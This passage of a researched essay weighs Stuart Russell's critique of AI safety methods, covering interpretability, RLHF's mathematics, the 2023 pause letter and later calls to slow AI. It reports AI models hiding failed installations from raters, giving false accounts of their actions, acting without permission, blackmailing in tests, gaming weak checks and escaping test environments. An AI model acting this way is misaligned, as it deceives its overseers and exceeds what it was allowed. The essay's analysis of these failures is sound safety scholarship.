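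Researchers would also have to explain how the parts work together, and on far longer inputs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits its tools revealed, even on prompts of only tens of words, while modern models produce thousands of words of reasoning. This obstacle is largely labour, and Anthropic suggested that AI might help with it, so it may shrink quickly. Asking the model to explain itself is no substitute. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of internal representations that Claude can report on and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing.

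A complete explanation of one reply would cover only that reply. A claim that a model will never do something covers every input, so it needs an argument that no combination of the model's parts can produce the behaviour, along with a limit on how wrong that argument could be. Interpretability is already better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe, because finding a circuit for deceiving users is enough to show the model is unsafe, while a researcher who finds no such circuit may have missed it.

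The Go study gives a small example of the difference. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of boards that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity was similar until the 26th layer of the network, where a few channels (groups of neurons) diverged sharply. This was useful work, but they knew which boards to compare only because the attacker had already found the flaw. I would be much more impressed if somebody found a flaw like the ring by studying a network's insides, and predicted which inputs would trigger it, before anybody had seen the network fail. A few successes of that kind on language models would do more to answer Russell than labelling any number of neurons.

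### Medicines that nobody fully understands

Russell often names medicines among the products whose makers have to prove safety before selling them, but a critic can use the same example against him. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century without a settled explanation of how it works, and scientists don't fully understand general anaesthetics either. Regulators approve drugs mainly on the results of trials in patients. The critic can argue that good test results might likewise be enough to approve a chatbot, even if nobody can fully explain how it works.

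Drug trials can substitute for understanding how a drug works partly because the patients in a well-run trial resemble those who will take the drug later. Nobody searches the population for the one person in a million whom the drug would kill and then gives it to them. According to Stellar Moments, Russell made a similar point in the January 2026 session when he contrasted AI with random hazards such as earthquakes, noting that malicious users actively look for a system's weaknesses. A pill also acts the same way in a trial as in ordinary use, whereas some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Finally, a pill stays in the body of the patient who swallowed it, but an AI system can send emails and recruit other systems.

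Antibiotics are the exception, because bacteria evolve resistance to them. An antibiotic can pass its trials with excellent results and stop working some years later, although the drug hasn't changed. So when a medicine faces something like an adversary, its trial results go out of date.

The medicines reply shows that Russell's claim is too broad. A strong safety claim can rest on a close match between the tests and the conditions of use, even without an understanding of the mechanism. For example, a regulator could reasonably approve an opaque neural network that reads chest X-rays in hospitals, as it would a drug, if the images come from the same kinds of machines as in the trial and nobody is trying to fool it. But Russell's complaint is about general-purpose chatbots and agents, which take any input from anybody and act in settings their developers have never seen. For these products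 the tests don't closely match the conditions of use, and that problem comes before the question of how much testing would be enough.

### Doubts that events have overtaken

Russell also said in his 2023 testimony that language models, besides having trouble with long sums, had no memory beyond the text in front of them and had difficulty devising complex plans. He thought that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce general intelligence. He said that a page from a book displays intelligent words without being intelligent, and that nobody knew where language models fell between the page and a person.

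Most of this is out of date, because models now keep notes for later use and work through long programming tasks. Russell was still sceptical in January 2026, when he cited Klarna, a payments company that replaced customer service staff with AI and reversed the decision six months later.

KataGo was both superhuman and opaque, so the opacity argument does not depend on these doubts. People also give more capable models more tools and freedom, which puts them in more untested situations.

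Opacity also helps explain why the doubts held up so badly. Russell suspected that ChatGPT had no coherent picture of the world partly because it had said in succession that an elephant is bigger than a cat and that neither is bigger than the other. He admitted that such evidence was anecdotal, because nobody understood how ChatGPT worked inside. He was inferring the system's limits from a few of its outputs, and a regulator who has only a company's test results is in much the same position.

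## Safety training as repair after the fact

After pretraining alone, a language model will continue instructions for poisoning someone as readily as a recipe, so companies train it further before they release it. Russell objects that they build a system nobody understands and then try to make it behave. He calls this "making AI safe" and argues for "making safe AI", which means beginning with a design that engineers can defend as safe before anyone switches it on.

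Russell compared AI with nuclear power when he spoke to the Senate in 2023. Regulators can require a new power station to follow an accepted template that engineers can more or less guarantee is safe, but no such template exists for AI. Developers have only methods that improve safety "after the fact", chiefly RLHF and constitutional AI. He called these methods "highly porous" and likened the resulting systems to reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

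Constitutional AI is a method related to RLHF, developed by Anthropic. The model ranks and criticises its own answers according to a list of principles written in English, so the company needs fewer human raters. Russell remarked that nothing guarantees that the machine's rankings match the ones people would give.

Russell's most worrying evidence that safety training can fail came from an experiment with students at MIT. Within an hour, chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. The researchers concluded that the existing training, which relied heavily on RLHF, was inadequate. Russell also criticised OpenAI's advice that customers avoid high-stakes uses altogether, because it left safety to users, many of whom may have little interest in preventing harm to others.

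Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the same hearing that his company's measures were "still far from perfect" but an important step forward, according to the *partial transcript of recent senate hearing discussing ai x*. Both witnesses thus accepted in 2023 that safety training sometimes failed. Whether more of the same training could prevent these failures depends partly on how RLHF works.

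### From rankings to a changed model

From many thousands of raters' choices between pairs of answers, the developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer *a* a score r(a). They assume that a rater prefers *a* to *b* with probability

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If two answers have the same score, the rater picks each one half the time. If *a* scores 2 points more than *b*, the rater picks *a* 88% of the time, and if *a* scores 5 points more, the rater picks *b* about once in 150 comparisons. The developers adjust the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The scores therefore reflect how consistently people prefer one kind of answer to another. They have no natural zero, because adding ten to every score doesn't change the differences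 between them.

The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, on the leash that Cohen and colleagues describe, whose tightness is β. When the model has struck the best balance between reward and penalty, the quantity r(y) − β log(new(y) / old(y)) has the same value for every answer y. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first answer would raise the reward that is left after the penalty. Rearranging gives the new probabilities:

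new(y) = old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Because e raised to any power is greater than zero, the new model can still give every answer the old model could, and training changes only how often it gives each one.

The table works this out for an invented case in which a model can give either a dangerous answer or an acceptable one.

| Old probability of the dangerous answer | How far its reward falls below the rest | New probability | Cases in a billion conversations |
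|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5β | about 0.00007 | about 68,000 |
| 0.01 | 16β | about 0.000000001 | about 1 |
| 0.99 | 5β | about 0.40 | about 400 million |

The result in the first row is a success by most standards, since training made the dangerous answer almost 150 times rarer. But a service with hundreds of millions of users would still produce it tens of thousands of times. This is what Russell meant when he told the senators that RLHF reduces the frequency of bad answers, "although not to zero".

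The last row shows why attackers do so much better than ordinary users. A penalty of 5β divides the odds of the dangerous answer by about 148, whatever those odds were. If an attacker finds a prompt that would almost certainly have led the old model to give the dangerous answer, the trained model still has a 40% chance of giving it. Developers can collect such prompts and train on them, which widens the reward gap on those prompts. But an attacker who finds one that the developers missed has the same advantage as the Go player who knew about the ring.

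Developers could also lower β. If the dangerous answer scores 5 points less than the rest, lowering β from 1 to 0.3 reduces its probability in the first row to less than one in a billion. But a lower β also magnifies the reward model's mistakes, just as it multiplied the cheating in the example of the model that rewrote its tests.

The formula describes training that has reached its ideal end point with a fixed reward model. Real training stops earlier, and a network that learns to refuse one request may also refuse similar ones, so the table does not predict actual failure rates. The formula does show that some bad answers will remain even after careful training, because the method reweights what the model already does.

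### Raters who see only part of what happened

The discussion so far has assumed that the rater judges the whole answer. That assumption becomes unrealistic once a model browses the web or runs programs on somebody's computer. People who click a thumbs-up in ChatGPT have usually not seen the pages it read, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on their clicks. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF teaches when raters see only part of what the model did. Russell is a co-author, as is Anca Dragan, who had also worked on the off-switch theorem.

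Their opening example is an assistant that installs software. When an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message where the user will see it or send it where nobody looks. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or broke something and hid the error.

Suppose that leaving the system alone is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, because somebody will have to find the fault later. A trusting rater who sees a clean log thinks it 90% likely that the assistant left the system alone. To her, the clean log is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. By the sigmoid formula, she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one about 99% of the time. If she could see everything, she would prefer it only 27% of the time. RLHF trains on her choices, so it teaches the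 assistant to hide errors.

The general result follows from simple bookkeeping. Lang and colleagues compare the true value of what a model did with the value it appears to have to someone who sees only part of it. Whenever the apparent value is higher, they call the difference the overestimation error, and whenever it is lower, the underestimation error. Averaged over everything the model does,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

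RLHF maximises apparent value, so if it settles on behaviour that is truly worse than the best available, that behaviour must look at least as good as the best. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always look the same to the rater, such behaviour must make the rater overestimate its value more than the best behaviour would, underestimate it less, or both. They call increasing the overestimation deceptive inflation, and the hidden error is an example. They call reducing the underestimation in a way that lowers the true value overjustification. For example, an assistant whose quiet success would leave the rater in doubt may learn to print pages of unnecessary logs.

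Deception in this sense requires only that the assistant earned higher rewards when the log was clean. The assistant needs no idea of the rater and no intention to mislead her. The result would hold for a machine that had never been trained on human text, so this part of the critique holds even if Russell is wrong about imitation producing goals.

Lang and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which models became deceptive when raters saw only part of the work or had little time to judge it. They also cite OpenAI's report that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important.

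The proof makes assumptions that a developer could try to change. It assumes that raters usually choose what looks better to them and make random mistakes, which Lang and colleagues admit is false but consider generous to RLHF. It also assumes that raters don't know how the model tends to behave. A rater who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average. Even a good general suspicion helps. A rater who thinks a clean log is 90% likely to hide a failure prefers the hidden failure only 40% of the time.

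Lang and colleagues also tried to repair the method. If developers know what the raters believed when making their choices, they can correct for it, which improved performance in small experiments. In some settings the corrected feedback is enough to recover what people really want, but in others it leaves enough ambiguity to permit arbitrarily bad results. Developers would also need a reliable description of what the raters believed, which is hard to get. Raters could instead ask the AI what it knows about the hidden events. That works only if the AI answers truthfully, and Lang and colleagues describe ensuring this as an unsolved problem.

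### An assistance game without the uncertainty

Russell called RLHF and constitutional AI porous, but both are closely related to assistance games, the approach he favours. In a footnote to his Senate testimony, he pointed out that assistance games include RLHF as a special case. In an assistance game, a machine can learn about a person's wishes from anything she does, while in RLHF it learns only from her choices between answers. The testimony also lists RLHF and constitutional AI, alongside assistance games, among the lines of research that could lead to AI that is safe by design.

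Russell's assistance game depends on the machine being uncertain about the true objective, which he argues would make it more controllable and deferential. Companies leave out this uncertainty, the part he cares about most. RLHF learns a score from people and then trains the model to maximise it. This is the standard model again, except that developers now estimate the objective from rankings instead of writing it down.

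In the off-switch example, a reward model would condense the robot's gamble, an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of −20, into its average of 4, so the training can't distinguish the risky plan from one that is certain to be worth 4. A machine that kept track of its uncertainty would ask the owner about the risky plan and expect 8, but would have nothing to ask about the certain one.

In an assistance game, the machine learns about the person while it works for her, so asking her a question can help immediately, whereas in RLHF most of the learning about people happens before release. According to InternetUA, Russell said in his October 2026 interview that it was a mistake to see alignment as a one-off process after which people can leave a system to run by itself.

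He overstates the difference if he means that companies align a model only once, since they retrain their models regularly and use feedback from customers. A model trained with RLHF can also learn to ask questions if raters like being asked, and it will then ask in the kinds of conversation where they rewarded asking. That may be good enough for an ambiguous request to book a restaurant, but it gives less assurance that the model will ask the right question in an unusual situation where that question has never come up.

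Russell also conceded in his footnote that assistance games were far from developed enough to serve as a template that regulators could impose on companies. Critics of RLHF can say precisely what it lacks, but in 2023 they had no finished alternative.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked for without checking back, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Earlier models had done better on both counts, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

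The reported behavior was milder than the word "deception" suggests. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model "wasn't always honest" with users about which actions it had taken. It would also proceed without permission and sometimes use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Pearl sees no sign of a new tendency to go rogue, and he notes that the model was less lazy than its predecessors.

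The model's false reports about its own actions fit the theory of Lang and colleagues, which predicts such reports when raters cannot see what a model does. The reduction in laziness may have a related cause. Training that rewards finished work should make a model give up less easily, and the same reward could make it less inclined to stop and ask. Both links are guesses, since other parts of the training could cause similar faults.

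The Information reported that Russell thought the decision was overdue. He can fairly count the episode as evidence for his charge, since one of the richest companies in the field, with years of experience in safety training, made a more capable model that was also less honest. Defenders of current methods can point out that the tests worked and the public never got the model. As Jackson says, OpenAI deserves credit for that, but he worries that the decision was left to a private company.

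OpenAI soon found a replacement. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety of the new models, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation.

A passed test is less reassuring if the company retrains models that fail than if it discards them. Suppose ten of a hundred models have a hidden fault and a test catches eight of them. If the company discards the eight, two of the remaining 92 models, or about 2%, are faulty. If it retrains the eight until they pass, and half of them learn to pass without losing the fault, six of the hundred models are faulty and the test can no longer find any of them. Discarding a model wastes a great deal of money, but it makes a pass better evidence that the remaining models are sound.

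### When the training carries over

KataGo's repairs against one ring attack left it open to the next, but some safety training of language models also works in situations it didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why*, the Anthropic study that traced Claude's blackmail to a gap in its safety training, tested several ways to close that gap in older Claude models. One was to train a model to advise users who face ethical dilemmas. This cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, even though the dilemmas in the training data were all the users'. It also helped to train the model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

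The obvious repair, training the model directly on cases like those in the test, did worse. It raised the model's test scores but did not improve its results in separate audits. Teaching the model to reason about other people's problems did change its behaviour outside the test. That goes against the strong version of Russell's charge, since training after the fact evidently can change more than the behaviour it targets. It supports a weaker version, in which companies under pressure to ship will train on the observed failure, see the score rise and believe they have fixed the problem.

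### The case for working on language models

Several people who helped build the human-compatible programme have gone to work on language models in industry. Dragan, a Berkeley professor and CHAI investigator, went to Google DeepMind to lead its work on AI safety and alignment. Rohin Shah, whose doctorate Dragan and Russell supervised, has led research there on the safety of highly capable AI. They have not rejected the theory, and Dragan co-wrote the paper proving that RLHF can reward deception, but they disagree with Russell about what to do with that result.

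Their case starts from two assumptions that Shah, Irpan, Dragan and colleagues make in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025): today's methods will remain the main route to AGI for the foreseeable future, and AGI could arrive soon. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches skilled people across most mental work. On these assumptions, a safety technique is useful only if developers can add it to their existing training. Russell granted much of this in 2023, when he told the senators that companies were unlikely to drop language models in the near future because billions of dollars were flowing into them. An alternative design would come too late to protect anyone if the dangerous systems were built first.

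Shah was already an optimist while at CHAI. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview with the research group AI Impacts, he estimated a chance of around 90% that AI would turn out safe even without extra effort from safety researchers. He expected progress to be gradual and thought developers would notice and correct problems as they came up. He also expected more powerful systems to be easier to interpret, because they would come to use the same concepts as people. His prediction about interpretability looks better now, given the recent work on single neurons. His prediction about gradual progress and correction looks more doubtful. OpenAI had a successor ready seven weeks after it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which leaves little time for correction between generations.

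Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. One is better training of the model itself, and the other limits what the model can reach and monitors what it does. This answers the criticism that safety training is porous, because training that lets some dangerous answers through can still be worth having if there is a second defence behind it. In the invented case above, RLHF left 68,000 dangerous answers in a billion. A separate monitor that caught 99% of them would leave 680.

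The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. They may not, because a model that has learned to hide errors from its raters may also hide them from a monitor that sees the same records. An attacker who gets past the model's training can also look for a prompt that gets past the monitor.

Researchers inside AI labs also work on the flaws that CHAI's theory identifies. If raters can't see everything, AI systems can help them, for instance by using one model to point out errors in another's work. Shah and colleagues call this amplified oversight. It targets the weakness that Lang and colleagues exposed, but the assisting models are also language models trained with similar methods.

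*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, including Shah, is another example, and it concerns the long-term planners that Cohen and Russell want to ban. It changes what reinforcement learning rewards. In ordinary training, an agent earns reward for an early step if that step leads to a high score later. In one test, a model writes checks for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded when the program passes. Ordinary training teaches it to write weak checks because they make the later step easier. Under MONA, the reward for each step depends only on that step and on whether an overseer thinks it looks sensible. The agent gains nothing from making the later step easier, and in the experiments it stopped using such tricks.

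An agent trained this way can't discover a good long-term strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Companies that compete on results have a reason to reject this limitation, and nothing in the research obliges them to accept it. Russell's objection is hardest for researchers inside these companies to answer on this point. They can show that a safer way to train exists, but their employers will decide how much capability to give up for it.

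Shah's optimism depends on faults appearing while models are still weak enough to correct. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults appeared in time, and OpenAI withheld the model. Developers might get no such warning from an assistant that had learned to hide its failed installations.

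## Why Russell and colleagues signed the 2023 pause letter

Shah's plan to correct faults as they appear requires enough time between one generation of models and the next. Russell joined a public call for that time by signing the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

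The signatories wanted a pause that included every major developer and that outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules that made advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted lasting measures from governments, including dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm caused by AI.

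Critics often attacked the letter for things it had not asked for. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. It suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computation used in a training run. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, so at first only OpenAI could have said exactly what the threshold was.

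The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and now has 31,810. Some early signatures were forged, including that of China's president, Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, Andrew Critch, a research scientist at Berkeley, and Bart Selman of Cornell, where CHAI has a branch. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan are not on the list, but it is only a sample. The institute says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others, while Russell told CNN that he wasn't involved in writing it. Both could be true if he only gave advice.

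### Russell's reasons

Russell's simplest reason for signing was that companies had developed a powerful technology without regulation to go with it. In a 2023 podcast interview with the World Economic Forum, he said a pause would let regulation "catch up".

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out that the first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and that people made them safer while driving them. Russell didn't expect this to work for language models, because their developers don't know why they misbehave. An engineer who knows why a car skids can design better brakes, but these developers can only train a model against each bad answer, which Russell compares to saying "bad dog" and hoping. He also thinks that people may not get a second chance with systems more powerful than themselves, because "once you lose control, you don't get it back".

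Another reason was GPT-4. Microsoft researchers who had spent weeks testing it reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence. Russell had mostly doubted that language models were a route to real intelligence, and he called this "a pretty shocking development". He gave his reasons for signing in a Guardian article on 2 April, which CHAI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023) summarises, and wrote that the Microsoft researchers could not say whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own.

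This reason depends on the claims that imitation can produce goals and that nobody can tell what those goals are. A system this capable would be less alarming if engineers could identify its goals, or if there were no reason to think it had any.

Russell told the World Economic Forum that GPT-4 had already shown "deliberate deception". In a test, it had persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a visual impairment. The institute described the same test more cautiously, saying that people could prompt GPT-4 into tricking the worker. A model that deceives on request is much weaker evidence of goals than one that deceives without being asked.

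Russell was not very worried about GPT-4 going rogue, because he thought language models were bad at long-term planning. He expected developers to fix that weakness, and in the meantime he worried about misuse. Someone could have GPT-4 read what a million people had posted online and write each of them an article designed to weaken their support for Ukraine. If the articles worked on one in ten, the sender could target 50 million people that afternoon. The pause would not have prevented this misuse, since GPT-4 was already on sale.

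Russell also thought that developers should solve the control problem before building general-purpose AI. He compared the companies to a nuclear industry that can't work out containment and so generates power from uncontained explosions. This reason depends most heavily on the opacity argument. He told CNN that because nobody knows how language models work, "there's no way to show that large language models and their descendants are ...".

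Russell told CNN that the field would have to redevelop its theory and algorithms on a new foundation, and he cited estimates that fewer than 100 people were working on this. If he was right, a six-month pause was far too short. He also did not have a full set of rules ready for regulators, although he could name a few, such as a ban on machines impersonating people. The pause makes more sense as an attempt to gain political attention than as time to solve a technical problem. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, conceded that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months but hoped the proposal would "help channel the political will".

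### The critics it cited

The letter's first citation was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models. All four objected to the letter. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on 31 March through DAIR, Gebru's research institute, they argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it.

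PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the statement at length. It raised concerns about exploited workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. It supported some of the institute's proposals but said that fearmongering about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. It also objected to treating ever larger models as inevitable, with the speed of their development the only choice left to society. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, managing director Sarah Myers West argued that the focus on hypothetical risks distracted from the regulation and enforcement already needed.

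The Future of Life Institute replied that it was concerned about both kinds of harm and had supported laws against present ones. Russell also discussed present harms when CNN asked him about the risks, starting with social media algorithms and then software that screens job applicants and discriminates by race or gender. His opacity argument applies to that software too, since a company that doesn't know how its system reached a decision can't properly explain it to a rejected applicant.

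The charge that the letter distracted from present harms is strongest against the pause itself. Delaying GPT-4's successor would not have helped the victims of the wrongful arrests that Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna later described in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The charge is weaker against the lasting measures, because liability and outside audits would help with present harms as well as future ones. Neither side measured whether the letter drew attention away from present harms.

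The quarrel was also about group identity. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) calls it a budding "identity-based conflict". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two fields were more or less the same until he learned that their members "despise each other". Russell feared that the debate over AI was becoming as tribal as the old one over nuclear power.

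### Seat belts for a car that doesn't exist

LeCun and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, thought a pause was unnecessary and unworkable. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* reproduces their April 2023 conversation, in which LeCun called a pause "a new wave of obscurantism". He favoured regulating products but not research. He thought it was too early to discuss how to make human-level AI safe, and compared doing so to designing seat belts for a car that didn't exist.

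LeCun also thought it very unlikely that people could be smart enough to build a superintelligent machine but not smart enough to give it good objectives. This contradicts Russell's King Midas argument, and later evidence supports Russell. Developers have built models that solve hard programming tasks but still learn reward hacks from badly written tests.

Russell and LeCun also disagree about why a machine might want power. LeCun argued that the urge to dominate comes from being a social species, so AI systems would have no reason to acquire it. Russell thinks language models might pick up such urges because they learn from the writing of a social species. His coffee robot would resist being switched off even without them.

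LeCun's distinction between research and products is more persuasive, since a model that stays in the laboratory can't mislead the public. But a model can do harm by escaping during testing, before any question of selling it arises. According to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that agents had broken out of test environments and carried out real cyberattacks.

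The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to restrict experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Ng thought Asilomar was a good idea because a new virus might really escape, but he considered an AI escape implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". The 2026 incidents fell far short of the takeover he had in mind, but systems did get out of their test environments within three and a half years. Russell took a different lesson from Asilomar. He cited one of its organisers, Paul Berg, who concluded that it is too late to regulate a new technology once commercial interests dominate the discussion, as they may already have done in AI by 2023.

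Ng's practical objection has held up better. He said that fiercely competing laboratories and countries would not slow down just because somebody asked them to, and that laws to slow progress would be terrible policy. He preferred more research on safety, and pointed out that later training had already made chatbots much less toxic. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) reports that Bill Gates and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also opposed the pause. Gates told Reuters that he didn't understand who was supposed to stop or whether every country would agree, and Schmidt said that a pause would simply benefit China.

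The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Russell said that China was already stricter, because its proposed rules required AI systems to output true information, which language models could not guarantee. He said many people saw this as a de facto ban. That turned out to be wrong, and Chinese companies went on to release the Qwen and Kimi models. Russell's doubts about control were a better argument, because if nobody can control a system, the country that builds it first is in as much danger as everyone else.

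### Too little, or too early

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay for Time magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, backed by force as a last resort. Nate Soares, who ran the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, did sign.

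If nobody can show that language models are safe, Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite ban is a more natural conclusion than a six-month pause. Russell could reply that a modest request is more likely to succeed, but the six-month pause wasn't adopted either.

Others thought the pause came too early. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* discusses a "surgical pause" just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have more advanced systems to experiment on. A long pause would also let rivals catch up, though a country two years ahead could stop for almost two years without losing its lead.

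A surgical pause would be a sensible way to use limited time if somebody could tell when the dangerous moment was near. Tests might reveal it, but Russell's critique gives reasons to doubt developers would recognise it. In 2023 the Microsoft researchers, who knew GPT-4 better than almost anyone outside OpenAI, couldn't tell whether it had goals. A surgical pause also does little for Russell's original purpose, because lawmakers are years behind and need to start early.

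### No pause, then a different demand

No laboratory paused. In April 2023 Russell took comfort from a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company would not be training GPT-5, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter had no effect on the pace of the industry.

In October 2025 Russell signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a new appeal from the Future of Life Institute that now has 134,015 signatures. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The Decoder describes superintelligence as AI that could outthink people at nearly every mental task.

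Russell said that this was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A moratorium like the one proposed in 2023 would have expired after a set time even if nobody had learned anything, whereas a safety requirement stays in force until somebody meets it. New aircraft designs face this kind of requirement and are not considered banned.

His description fits only the statement's scientific condition. The other condition, public buy-in, is not a safety measure, and a developer could convince every scientist and still fail it because people didn't want such machines. If Russell is right about opacity, the scientific condition would amount to a ban on building superintelligence from today's language models, since nobody could produce the required evidence. He accepts that result and blames the companies for choosing the technology.

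Russell has since become more insistent. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports pre-trial testimony from December 2025 in which he doubted that it was sensible to make such systems more capable. In February 2026 he said that the heads of the big AI companies understood the danger but that only governments acting together could slow or stop the race, according to Business Recorder's *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

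### When the laboratories' own staff asked

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a related request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the employees wanted to make sure the option would exist if it were needed later. The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) wrongly makes this sound like a demand to slow down immediately.

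The statement had 1,171 signatures the day after its release and later more than 1,300. Dario Amodei, Dragan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Saachi Jain, who two months later explained why OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, also signed. Almost a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's (2026) count in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list on GitHub.

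The employees share only some of Russell's reasons. They don't mention imitation or claim that language models are the wrong technology. They fear that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also say that competition prevents any single company or country from slowing down alone. The Future of Life Institute had guessed in 2023 that the laboratories might privately want a pause but feel unable to take one, and the employees' statement supports that guess. The statement also shows how much opinion at Meta has changed since LeCun dismissed the pause as premature. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist in 2026, wrote in his comment that the laboratories were "very close" to AI that could beat the best people on almost every measure.

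OpenAI then stopped some of its own work twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

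| | What stops | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, at every laboratory | At least six months | The passage of time, with shared safety rules expected by then |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence, by anyone | No fixed period | Scientific consensus and public support |
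| Staff letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Two weeks | OpenAI's decision |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI's decision |

OpenAI's pauses weaken the claim that laboratories can't stop. The company interrupted its most valuable work for 11 days and still launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But a company loses little of its lead in a short pause, so these episodes provide almost no evidence about whether rivals would agree to stop together for six months.

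The September pause also addressed a different kind of problem from the one that worried Russell. OpenAI could find the cause of its incident and close the route the model had used to reach the internet. That is the ordinary safety engineering LeCun described, in which people discover a fault and correct it. Russell wanted a pause because he thought language models might have faults that nobody could find, and repairing a known fault before restarting doesn't rule those out.

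## What they asked legislators to do, and what was enacted

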